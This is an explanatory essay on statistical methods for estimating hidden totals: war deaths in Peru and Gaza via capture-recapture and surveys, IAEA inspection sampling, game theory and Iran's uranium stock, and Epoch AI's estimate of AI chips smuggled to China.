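lower bound = n + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The estimate assumes that a given death is equally likely to appear on each list, and that its appearance on one list doesn't affect its chance of appearing on another. Some deaths may be more likely to be recorded than others. Under these assumptions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the expected number of unrecorded deaths is at least the amount added to n, with equality only if all deaths are equally likely to be recorded.

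For the three lists with 60% and 10% coverage, about 603 names appear on at least one list, 265 on exactly one and 230 on exactly two, so the bound is about 706. This is lower than the log-linear estimate of 771, but an analyst can rely on it without knowing anything about the hard-to-reach places. With two lists of equal length the bound is the same as ab/c, so the earlier figure of 662 would have been correct as a minimum.

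If the assumption is false, the calculated minimum can exceed the true total. For the independent lists of 400 and 300 names, it is 1,021 when the true total is 1,000, because the lists differ in coverage. For the organizations that divided town and countryside between them, it is 2,042, about twice the true total. Even when the assumption holds, the minimum can still be too high, because the observed f₁ and f₂ vary by chance. As with the worst-case ranges for the hundred sites, the only figure that needs no model is the number of units already seen, here the different names on the lists. Even that count is correct only if the names are genuine and correctly matched.

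### Peru: 25,000 recorded deaths and 69,000 estimated

From 1980 to 2000, the Peruvian state fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. In 2003 a team at the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, including the statistician Patrick Ball, used records of about 25,000 deaths to estimate that the conflict had killed about 69,000 people.

Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019) describe the method. The team combined the commission's own testimonies with five other databases, divided the country into 59 areas and fitted log-linear models. Estimating each area separately was sensible because some parts of Peru were much easier to document than others. But the other databases contained few killings by the Shining Path, probably because human rights groups had concentrated on abuses by the state. In 50 of the 59 areas, the lists overlapped too little to estimate the Shining Path's killings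 directly. The team therefore made one estimate for all perpetrators and another for the state, and attributed the difference to the Shining Path.

This subtraction had political consequences, because the state had committed most of the recorded killings, while the estimates identified the Shining Path as the main perpetrator. It also adds uncertainty, since errors in both estimates carry over into the difference. If the total for an area were 1,000 with a standard error of 100, and the state's part were 600 with a standard error of 80, the remaining 400 would have a standard error of about 128 (assuming the two errors were unrelated).

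The economist Silvio Rendón challenged the procedure in *Capturing Correctly* (2019). He estimated the Shining Path's killings directly in the nine areas where that was possible and extrapolated to the rest of the country. He also accounted for records with no known perpetrator, which the commission had put into one group. PoliSciData's summary puts his total at about 48,000, with the state responsible for a much larger share.

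Manrique-Vallier and Ball replied that the nine areas were not a fair sample. Two lists overlap heavily when they have already recorded most of the deaths, so areas with enough overlap for a direct estimate tend to be those with few unrecorded deaths. To test this, they applied Rendón's method to Chungui district, where an additional database contained many Shining Path victims. Without that database, the method gave an estimate of 206 deaths, with an interval of 204 to 208, although the records available in 2003 already contained 422.

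Manrique-Vallier and Ball also had new data from the Census for Peace, a survey of victims that Peru's Ministry of Women and Social Development carried out between 2001 and 2006. Matching it to the commission's records raised the number of known Shining Path victims from 9,336 to 17,687. This was more than the 15,089 they gave as Rendón's estimate of the total, recorded and unrecorded. They calculated that 15,089 would be possible only if the two sources shared at least 63% more Shining Path victims than the 4,091 they had matched.

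In a reply, Rendón put his direct estimate at 18,341 and pointed out that 17,687 is much closer to his figure than to the commission's 31,331. He also objected that the subtraction method produced negative numbers of killings, and called for the estimates to be retracted.

But 17,687 is a count of known victims, so a good estimate of the total should exceed it by the number still unknown. If there were only 18,341 Shining Path victims, the Census for Peace must have found 93% of those missing from the commission's data but only 44% of those in it. That is a very large difference, even though some families may have seen no reason to report a death twice. Treating the two sources as independent lists of 9,336 and 12,442 names, with 4,091 in common, gives an estimate of about 28,400 victims, fairly close to the commission's figure.

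The same rough calculation works for the whole conflict. The census had 20,468 names, of which 7,457 were among the commission's 25,000 or so, which gives a total of about 68,600. This is surprisingly close to 69,000, partly by luck, since missed matches would make the result too high and villages that neither survey reached would make it too low. The agreement is still better evidence than a second model fitted to the old data, because the census took place separately.

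This does not show that the commission's method was the best available. Manrique-Vallier and Ball say they are not defending its original results, and they agree with Rendón that records without a perpetrator need proper treatment. When they compared the typical errors of the two methods in one area, Rendón's did better only if the true number of Shining Path victims was less than about 15% above the known number.

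Later estimates fall on either side of the commission's. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) uses seven lists and a flexible latent class model to produce a conservative estimate of 58,234 (interval 56,741 to 61,289) and a more liberal one of 65,958 (interval 61,462 to 75,387). Both estimates attribute more deaths to the Shining Path than to the armed forces. The two intervals do not overlap, even though the same team calculated both, so each clearly leaves out some of the uncertainty about the model. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) reanalyzes the 2003 data and estimates 69,970 deaths, assuming that the commission's list and the ombudsman's are independent among similar deaths.

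Peru has no complete register of the dead that could settle the matter. The commission's records and the census together name about 38,000 people.

### Gaza: three lists from an ongoing war

Researchers in Peru had years to collect and match records, but Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated deaths in Gaza while the war was still going on. In a 2025 *Lancet* study, they estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury between October 7, 2023 and June 30, 2024, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The Gaza Ministry of Health, part of the Hamas-run administration, had reported 37,877. According to LSHTM's summary of the study, *Gaza*, 41% of the estimated deaths were missing from the official count, which makes the estimate 70% higher than the count.

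According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, the first of the three lists was the ministry's register, which came mainly from hospital morgues. The second came from an online form that the ministry opened in January 2024, after the normal registration system had broken down. The form asked for each victim's name, age, identity number and place of death. The researchers compiled the third list by hand from obituaries on social media. The lists overlapped relatively little, which suggested that many deaths were on none of them.

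Dependence between these lists could bias the estimate in either direction. A family with internet access could both fill in the form and post an obituary, which would make the estimate too low. A family whose relative was already in the morgue records might not bother with the form, which would make it too high. Francesco Checchi, one of the study's authors, notes that some deaths are particularly hard to record, such as when a strike kills a whole family or when people bury a relative near home without going through a morgue. The estimate leaves out deaths that had no chance of appearing on any list.

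Brown (2025), in *Searching for High-Quality, Unbiased, Honest Statistical Research*, objects to nearly every step. He says the online form contributed 7,581 names and the obituaries 3,190, with 548 in common, which gives an estimate of 44,130 deaths. The other two pairs of lists, according to him, give 52,034 and 79,686. The study's interval excludes all three figures, which Brown takes as a sign that the analysis contradicts itself.

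This objection is weaker than it looks. Each of the three figures assumes that the two lists in the pair are independent. Figures this far apart suggest that at least one pair is not, which is why a model that allows dependence is used. Its estimate need not match any of the three figures. Brown is right, though, that the spread is a warning about how much the estimates depend on the assumptions.

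Brown's point about matching is stronger. The researchers had to match people by name, age, sex and identity number, and some records were in Arabic and others in English. He calculates that if 7.5% of the names on the lists were duplicates, the method's estimate would almost equal the ministry's count. This is correct for the pair of lists that gives 44,130, and about 90 missed matches would have the same effect. But removing 7.5% of the names from every list would still leave the other two pairs' estimates at about 44,500 and 68,200.

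Brown also objects that people were entering and leaving Gaza, so the population was not fixed. That would matter for a count of residents, but the method estimates how many people died before a certain date, and nobody can leave that group. He does not claim that the estimate is too high. He thinks the true figure is unlikely to be much below the ministry's and could be much above it.

Specialists who accepted the main finding still thought the interval was too narrow. Ball, who was not involved in the study, called it strong but said a range of 47,457 to 88,332 might have been better to present because it covers all the models the researchers fitted. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, said the analysis had convinced him that the official count was too low, but that a precise figure such as 41% was less useful. Ball's whole range lies above the ministry's count of 37,877,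 but the data cannot rule out models that the researchers did not try.

### A household survey as a separate check

Spagat later led a survey that used none of the lists. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports on its interviews with 2,000 households between December 30, 2024 and January 5, 2025. Interviewers asked one person in each household to name everyone who had lived there on October 6, 2023, and only then asked what had happened to each of them. This order made it harder for respondents to add relatives from other households. The sample covered 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently.

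The researchers weighted each person in the sample by the number of people in Gaza that person represented, as in the Horvitz-Thompson method, and adjusted the weights to match the prewar population. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to January 5, 2025, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had reported 49,090 for the same period, which is 34.7% lower.

The earlier study stopped in June 2024, so we can compare it with the survey by dividing each estimate by the ministry's count at the time. The ratio was 1.70 in June and 1.53 in January. If it had stayed at 1.70, there would have been about 83,300 deaths by January, which is within the survey's interval. The two methods agree reasonably well, and because they rely on different assumptions, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between several models of the same three lists.

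Household interviews and forms filled in by household members both miss households in which nobody survived, although a hospital might still have recorded those deaths. The survey teams also could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where 20 to 22% of the prewar population remained, so the survey used people displaced from those areas to represent those still there. Spagat and colleagues calculate that higher mortality in those areas could raise the estimate by 7 to 27%. They also counted as alive an estimated 12,200 people whose relatives had reported them missing.

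The estimate could also be too high because one of the ten interview teams recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. The researchers say that this team worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to families with casualties, and that its interviews showed no discrepancies, whether or not a supervisor was present. Leaving the team out reduces the estimate to 64,100 (interval 54,100 to 74,100), still above the ministry's count.

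In 2026 the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin published a letter criticizing the survey, based on its public data. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, they found anomalies among interviewers, departures from the stated sampling method and conflicts with other demographic data. Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* adds the concern that more than one household may have reported the same death. Spagat and colleagues had argued in their paper that people did not seem to be adding relatives, because households in the sample averaged 4.9 members, compared with 5.5 in the population. This is some evidence against widespread double counting, but it does not address the criticisms of the interviewers or the sampling.

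*Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026) reports that the official total had passed 72,200 by March 16, 2026. That figure includes more than a year of later deaths, so it cannot confirm or refute either estimate, though a complete register with dates of death could.

### Who gains from a higher or lower count

In Peru, the division of blame mattered at least as much as the total. The armed forces and their defenders had reason to want a large share of the deaths attributed to the Shining Path, while the group's sympathizers and people seeking to prosecute soldiers had reason to want a large share attributed to the state. A high total could support the case for reparations, and a low one could make the conflict seem less of a national failure.

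In Gaza, a high count, especially of civilians, strengthens Hamas's case against the Israeli campaign and adds to the pressure on Israel to end it. A low count, or a high proportion of fighters among the dead, supports Israel's claim that its use of force was proportionate. Hamas could also have reasons to conceal how many of its fighters died. Families may want recognition for relatives who died of other causes or disappeared, which Brown thinks inflated the lists. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* mentions the suspicion that the ministry inflated its data for political reasons, and cites several studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting. Still, a count that is too low overall could contain some false entries.

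The effect of false names on a capture-recapture estimate depends on whether they appear on one list or both. If someone adds 40 invented names to the 400-name list in the first example, none of them match and the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,100. If the same 40 names go on both lists, the overlap grows from 120 to 160 and the estimate falls to 935. In Gaza, the ministry ran two of the three sources, a register and an online form. If it had added the same invented victims to both, the estimate from that pair of lists would probably have fallen. If it had added different ones to each, the estimate would have risen.

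## Nuclear inspections of declared stocks

The holder gives nuclear inspectors a list of what it owns, and the inspectors choose which items on the list to check. The observers in the earlier cases had neither advantage and had to work with whatever evidence reached them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons with it. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the agency tests whether the declaration is true. If the state is honest, the total is known, and the inspectors try to find out how much of it, if any, is missing.

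### From the list to the measurement

Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports. They count the stored items, such as fuel assemblies or drums of powder, and select some at random to measure. To measure an item, they can take a quick radiation reading or send a small sample to a laboratory for more precise analysis.

Counting is not enough, because an operator who has removed material can still make the count match the declaration. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists known methods of concealment, including replacing missing fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another plant for the length of the inspection.

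The agency plans its checks around the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is currently 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 in high enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% the isotope U-235). These amounts allow for losses during processing, so they are not critical masses.

### How many items to check

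Suppose a store holds N items, of which the operator has emptied d. If inspectors check n items at random, a given empty item escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing all of them, and solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency wants to find at least one defective item whenever enough items are defective to supply a significant quantity. That number, d, depends on how much material each item holds. The table applies the rule to a store of 1,000 plutonium items.

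| Plutonium per item | Items that add up to 8 kg | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 kg | 50 | 58 | 14 |
| 1.6 kg | 5 | 451 | 129 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 950 | 500 |

(The rule is an approximation. For the 95% column, the exact calculation gives 57, 450 and 950.)

Inspectors need to check more items in a larger store, because the amount that matters stays at 8 kg however large the store is. They would need about 580 checks for 10,000 of the smallest items, compared with 58 for 1,000. Pollsters, by contrast, can use about the same sample size for a town as for a country.

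The rule also assumes that all items hold the same amount of material. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that this is usually at least somewhat untrue. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, a later paper, models an operator who takes all the material from as few items as possible.

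A hypothetical store holds 1,000 items averaging 0.5 kg of plutonium, so a significant quantity should take 16 items, and the rule calls for 171 checks. But half the items hold 0.8 kg and half hold 0.2 kg. An operator could get 8 kg by emptying ten of the large items, and 171 random checks would detect this only 85% of the time. Inspectors can restore the 95% chance of detection by sampling the two sizes separately, with 130 checks on the large items and 37 on the small ones. This takes four fewer checks in total and works for any mixture of items the operator empties.

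### What a clean sample rules out

If inspectors check 58 of the 1,000 smallest items and find nothing wrong, the best estimate of the number of empty items is zero. The upper limit is just under 50, because if 50 or more were empty, the sample would have included at least one of them at least 95% of the time. The inspectors can therefore conclude that less than 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but they could easily have missed a smaller loss. If 20 items were empty, a loss of 3.2 kg, there would be a 30% chance that the sample included none of them.

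Like the upper limit from serial numbers, this limit can be wrong by chance, and it requires random selection. The wartime analysts had to assume that their captured tanks were a random sample, but inspectors can choose items by lottery. An item's chance of selection then doesn't depend on whether it is empty, whatever the operator has done.

The calculation so far assumes that inspectors recognize an empty item when they check it. If a dummy passes the test half the time, 58 checks have only a 77% chance of exposing 50 empty items. The upper limit then doubles to about 100 items, or 16 kg.

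An operator can also take a little plutonium from many items. Removing half from each of 100 items yields 8 kg, and so does removing a tenth from each of 500. A quick test may miss the smaller losses, but more items have them, so inspectors need to check fewer items to find one. By the same rule, they need to check about 30 items with a test that can detect a half-empty item, and about 6 with a test that can detect a missing tenth. They can therefore use a quick test on many items and a more sensitive, expensive one on a few.

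This works less well once the loss per item is as small as the measurement error. Removing 5% from all 1,000 items would also yield 8 kg. If each measurement has a random error of 5%, measuring one item reveals little. The average of 58 measurements has a random error of 0.7%, so the shortfall would stand out. An instrument that reads 5% too high every time would hide the loss, however many items the inspectors measured.

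Plants that process powders or liquids have fewer separate items to count, so the agency examines their *material unaccounted for*, which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) describes how the agency combines this figure with paired measurements, usually one by the operator and one by an inspector. Suppose the figure for a large plant has a standard error of 10 kg of plutonium. Even if the material unaccounted for is zero, the 95% upper limit on the loss is about 16 kg, or two significant quantities. The agency also has to use earlier inspections to estimate the size of the measurement errors, which adds more uncertainty.

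### Why inspections have to be unpredictable

If an operator knows that inspectors never move the front drums to reach the back ones, it can empty every drum at the back. The inspectors' formula would still give an upper limit of 50 empty drums when 500 were empty.

The same problem arises with the timing of visits, which can be treated as a game between a state and an inspector. Suppose the state gains 1 from cheating unseen, loses 4 if caught, and neither gains nor loses by complying.

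| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| State cheats | −4 | +1 |
| State complies | 0 | 0 |

If the inspector visits with probability q, cheating brings the state an average of (1 − q) − 4q, or 1 − 5q. This is zero when q is 20%, so a state that expects more frequent visits is better off complying. But if the inspector makes the same number of visits on a published timetable, coming every fifth week, the state can cheat in the other four weeks and gain 1 each time.

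The required frequency of visits rises with what the state stands to gain. If the gain is 16 and the penalty is still 4, the inspector has to visit 80% of the time. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The game is therefore more useful for explaining why visits should be random than for deciding how many to make.

An inspector can also do better by making a binding promise about how often it will visit. Suppose the inspector loses 1 for each visit and 10 for each undetected violation, and that a visit would prevent the larger loss. If the state never cheated, the inspector would be tempted to stop visiting, and then the state would start to cheat. Without a commitment, the two settle at a point where the state cheats 10% of the time and the inspector loses an average of 1 per period. An inspector who commits to visiting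 slightly more than 20% of the time makes compliance the state's best choice and loses only about 0.2. In 1966, the mathematician Michael Maschler developed this idea of an inspector who announces a strategy and keeps to it. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) likewise describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behavior.

Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation introduced the first such game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). He asked how to spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. This is difficult because a state can see when the inspector has no visits left.

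With one visit, two periods and the payoffs above, an even chance of visiting in either period would be a poor plan, because the state could cheat safely in the second period if the visit came in the first. The inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of one in six and otherwise save the visit for the second. The state then gains 1 − 5/6, or 1/6, on average by cheating at once. It also averages 1/6 if it waits and cheats only after an early visit, compared with 1 if the date of the visit were fixed.

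von Stengel (2014) generalizes Dresher's game and shows that an inspector who commits to the right random strategy can induce legal behavior for as long as inspections remain. In the two-period example, a slightly higher probability than one in six makes the state wait, and it cheats only if the visit has already taken place.

The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Errors in an ordinary test are not deliberate, but in an inspection an opponent chooses which items to falsify and by how much, so the inspector has to plan for the falsification that is hardest to detect.

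### Sites that are on no list

All these calculations cover only material that the state has declared. An undeclared plant is not on the list, so inspectors cannot select it, however many declared items they check. The same limit would apply to inspections of AI chips in declared data centers.

The IAEA began to give this problem more weight in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states with comprehensive agreements. It now distinguishes between whether a declaration is *correct*, meaning that the declared material is there, and whether it is *complete*. In 1997 it adopted a model additional protocol that gives inspectors broader access to information and places. For example, states that accept it have to report on their uranium mines, which lets the agency check whether the amount of uranium entering the system fits what is declared later.

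For a state with both agreements in force, the agency can draw what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It draws this conclusion when it has reviewed all its information, including environmental samples, and found no indication of diversion or undeclared activity. The conclusion is a judgment and has no stated chance of error, as a result from a random sample would, because nobody knows how likely a secret plant would be to leave a trace.

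### Tags

If a treaty limits a country to 1,000 missiles, an inspector who sees one missile in a forest cannot tell whether it is permitted. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that a complete ban is easier to verify, because a single sighting proves a violation. A ban also ends the training, testing and repair work that could hide an illegal force.

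They propose giving numerical limits some of the same advantage. Each side receives one tag for every weapon the treaty allows and attaches the tags to its weapons. An inspector who finds an untagged weapon then has proof of a violation without counting the rest.

Suppose a state has 1,100 missiles under a limit of 1,000. Without tags, an inspector would have to show that more than 1,000 different missiles exist. With tags, about 32 random sightings give a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 extra missiles. The sightings do not have to come from declared bases, so tagging can expose some violations that sampling from a declared list would miss.

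A state would try to keep its untagged missiles out of sight, but hiding them all the time would make it harder to maintain them or train crews. The tags must be hard to copy or move between missiles, or the state could use one tag for several missiles.

*Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) considers using tags for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which might have limited more than 140,000 items in 21 countries. A government might, however, refuse to let anyone attach a device to a nuclear warhead. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits a proposal from Sandia National Laboratories, the "Buddy Tag", which stays separate from the warhead. Inspectors check that a site has a tag for every warhead, and they arrive at short notice so that the host has little time to bring in tags from another site.

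### Iran after June 2025

A verified figure applies to the day of the measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can normally carry it forward without measuring everything again, because seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material. The IAEA calls this *continuity of knowledge* and lost it in Iran in June 2025.

The agency inspected Iranian facilities almost daily until June 13, when Israel began to attack several of them, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency then stopped its inspections. The United States bombed three of the facilities on June 22, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

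The IAEA had good knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium stock up to June 13, 2025. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated June 4, the agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on that day. It had verified 432.9 kg of this, or 98%. The other 8 kg would contain less than a fifth of a significant quantity, so even a large error in that part would hardly matter.

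The full 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports a similar estimate from Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, who warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

The bounds on the present stock are much wider. The strikes could have destroyed some of the material or Iran could have used it, so the lower bound on what remains is zero. For an upper bound, we can start with the 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium that Iran held as uranium hexafluoride gas, the form used for enrichment. Its stated enrichment levels imply at most 386 kg of U-235. Recovering all of that U-235 at 60% enrichment, which no real plant could do, would bring the total to about 1,080 kg. This is an upper bound only if Iran used no other uranium.

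To set a tighter bound, the agency would need a limit on how fast Iran can enrich uranium, and it does not have one. In February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make and assemble the machines that enrich uranium, called centrifuges, so it does not know how many centrifuges exist. It has also never inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Its first visit was due on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

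The best estimate may have changed much less than the bounds. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in October he said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran stored the 60% uranium, but could not show what the vehicles carried.

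Inspectors have visited some undamaged sites since the 2025 war, including the Bushehr power plant in June and September 2026. They can learn little about the missing uranium from these visits, because Iran decides which sites to open. The agency listed 22 declared facilities in its June report but had access only to the three units at Bushehr during that reporting period.

On November 13, 2026, the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. It had lost continuity of knowledge 17 months earlier, and it estimates that turning high enriched uranium compounds into metal weapon components takes only one to three weeks. Six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

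Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is only weak evidence that it has diverted anything. A state that had moved the uranium to a secret weapons program would keep inspectors out, but so might a state that feared their findings would help its enemies choose targets. Iran has told the agency that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks, and the US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

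Even if the inspectors returned in full, the question might remain unresolved. If they found 400 kg of the 60% uranium, the missing 41 kg would contain about 25 kg of U-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. They would then have to work out whether the bombing had scattered or buried it or someone had removed it.

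## AI chips smuggled to China

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export advanced AI chips to China. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia. Smugglers use front companies and false paperwork to get some of them into China, and no public record shows how many. Analysts of chip smuggling have only indictments, news investigations and customs records to work from, whereas nuclear inspectors can start from a declaration.

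*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, is the most detailed public estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled to China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured in rated 8-bit operations per second. The newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The estimate covers chips physically inside China and excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally permit.

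Epoch estimated the total smuggled in two ways and combined the estimates. One starts from chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and the other from the resale market for smuggled chips within China. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of the results.

### Twelve alleged cases

Epoch's diversion table lists twelve cases from indictments and news reports, totaling about 282,000 H100e. Two of the cases account for 89% of that total.

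The larger case, with 141,000 H100e, involves the American server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse several people connected with the company of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a firm in Southeast Asia. The indictment says that most of that firm's servers went on to China, but the only specific value it gives for those shipments is $510 million. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

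The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The estimate of 111,000 H100e for Megaspeed represents the missing 50,000 chips, which could be in China, in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Counting only the $510 million from Supermicro and nothing from Megaspeed gives about 59,000 H100e instead of 282,000. Even 59,000 is a lower bound only if the remaining allegations are true and the chips reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* describes a Taiwanese case in which the authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, of which 74 reached China.

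### From 282,000 to 530,000

Epoch discounts the allegations and then divides by a detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that has been discovered. This rate serves as the inclusion probability in the Horvitz-Thompson formula, with one value for all chips. Its median is about 25%. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives 1.13 million, more than twice the published diversion median of 530,000.

The discounts explain most of the difference. Epoch assumes $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints of these ranges are about 106,000 and 55,500 H100e. Adding 30,000 for the smaller cases gives 191,000. Epoch also assumes reporting is 80% accurate (90% interval: 61 to 94%), which reduces the figure to 153,000. Dividing by 0.25 then gives 612,000.

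That is still 15% above the published median. The rest of the gap cannot be reconstructed, because Epoch gives ranges for the two large cases but not the shapes of the distributions, and it adjusted individual cases further without saying by how much. If a typical draw for Megaspeed was a quarter of the missing chips instead of half, the result would be about 523,000. A larger discount on the small cases would also narrow the gap.

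The detection rate matters much more than any of these details.

| Detection rate | Total, from 282,000 alleged | Total, from 153,000 after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Moving the rate from 10% to 80% changes the total eightfold. The last column ranges from 191,000 to 1.53 million, covering almost all of Epoch's 90% interval for the diversion side (180,000 to 1.6 million).

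Epoch gives two different ranges for the detection rate, a crucial input. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% and a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the actual model. Epoch used lognormal distributions for the number of vendors, and the median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of the ends of its interval. This gives 24.5% for the footnote's interval and 28% for the main text's.

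The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on so few large cases. If each smuggling scheme had a 25% chance of exposure, independently of the others, the estimate of 612,000 would have a standard deviation of about 330,000, even if the analyst knew that probability exactly. If the Supermicro scheme had stayed secret, the same calculation would have given 274,000.

Large schemes may also be easier to detect than small ones. If the detection rate were 50% for the two large cases and 10% for the rest, the total would be about 500,000, close to Epoch's median. But nearly half of the total would come from small traders, compared with a sixth if every case had the same rate. That difference would matter to a government deciding whether to investigate server makers or airport couriers.

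### How researchers measure undetected evasion

Epoch explains its median only in a footnote. Epoch says that detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced its choice, and that chip smuggling is more like these crimes than like drug smuggling because it involves an element of financial fraud. The footnote does not name the studies behind either figure.

Researchers can study tax evasion because tax authorities such as the US Internal Revenue Service audit some people at random. Random selection does not correct for hidden income that examiners overlook.

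Jonathan Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) presents a method for jointly estimating how likely people are to break a rule, given their circumstances, and how likely an inspector is to notice. The method relies partly on differences between inspectors. Suppose two tax examiners receive similar returns, and one finds evasion on 40% of them while the other finds it on 20%. The second examiner has probably missed at least half of the evasion. The comparison does not reveal what both examiners missed, so the analyst still has to assume how much evasion the better one catches.

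That assumption matters most for evasion that almost no examiner can find. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compared random audits with other IRS enforcement data and found that random audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits appear on their owners' tax returns. After correcting for this, the paper estimated that the top 1% fail to report more than 20% of their true income, including 6 percentage points from sophisticated evasion that random audits do not detect.

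Gerald Auten and David Splinter argue that corrections of this kind assign too much hidden income to the top, and that more of it belongs further down the income distribution, according to audit data. The disagreement is hard to resolve because it concerns income that no examiner found.

The 33% for corporate fraud matches a result in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), which used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. If that scrutiny exposed nearly all fraud, and Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the normal detection rate is the rate of exposed fraud among other companies divided by the rate among Andersen's clients. For example, if fraud was exposed at 3% of other companies and 9% of Andersen's clients, a third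 of fraud would normally come to light.

### Whether the rate applies to chips

A detection rate from random audits is the share of hidden income that examiners find on the returns they audit. If they find 25% of the hidden income on those returns, and the IRS audits one return in a hundred at random, the audits uncover only about 0.25% of all hidden income. Nobody audits a random sample of chip buyers, so Epoch needs the share of all smuggled chips that is detected, which could well be lower than 25%.

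The detection rate could also be higher. Epoch points out that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender once can reveal years of earlier shipments. By contrast, a tax examiner who finds one hidden account does not necessarily find the others.

The objection about sophisticated evasion also applies to chips. According to Tom's Hardware, prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants used substitute servers and moved identification labels during audits to hide where the real servers had gone. Smugglers who buy through shell companies unknown to regulators are even harder to catch, as are operators of undeclared nuclear plants.

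Chips smuggled in late 2025 had only a few months to be detected before Epoch published its estimate, so a detection rate that fits 2024 is probably too high for 2025. Wartime analysts faced the same problem with tanks too new to have reached the front.

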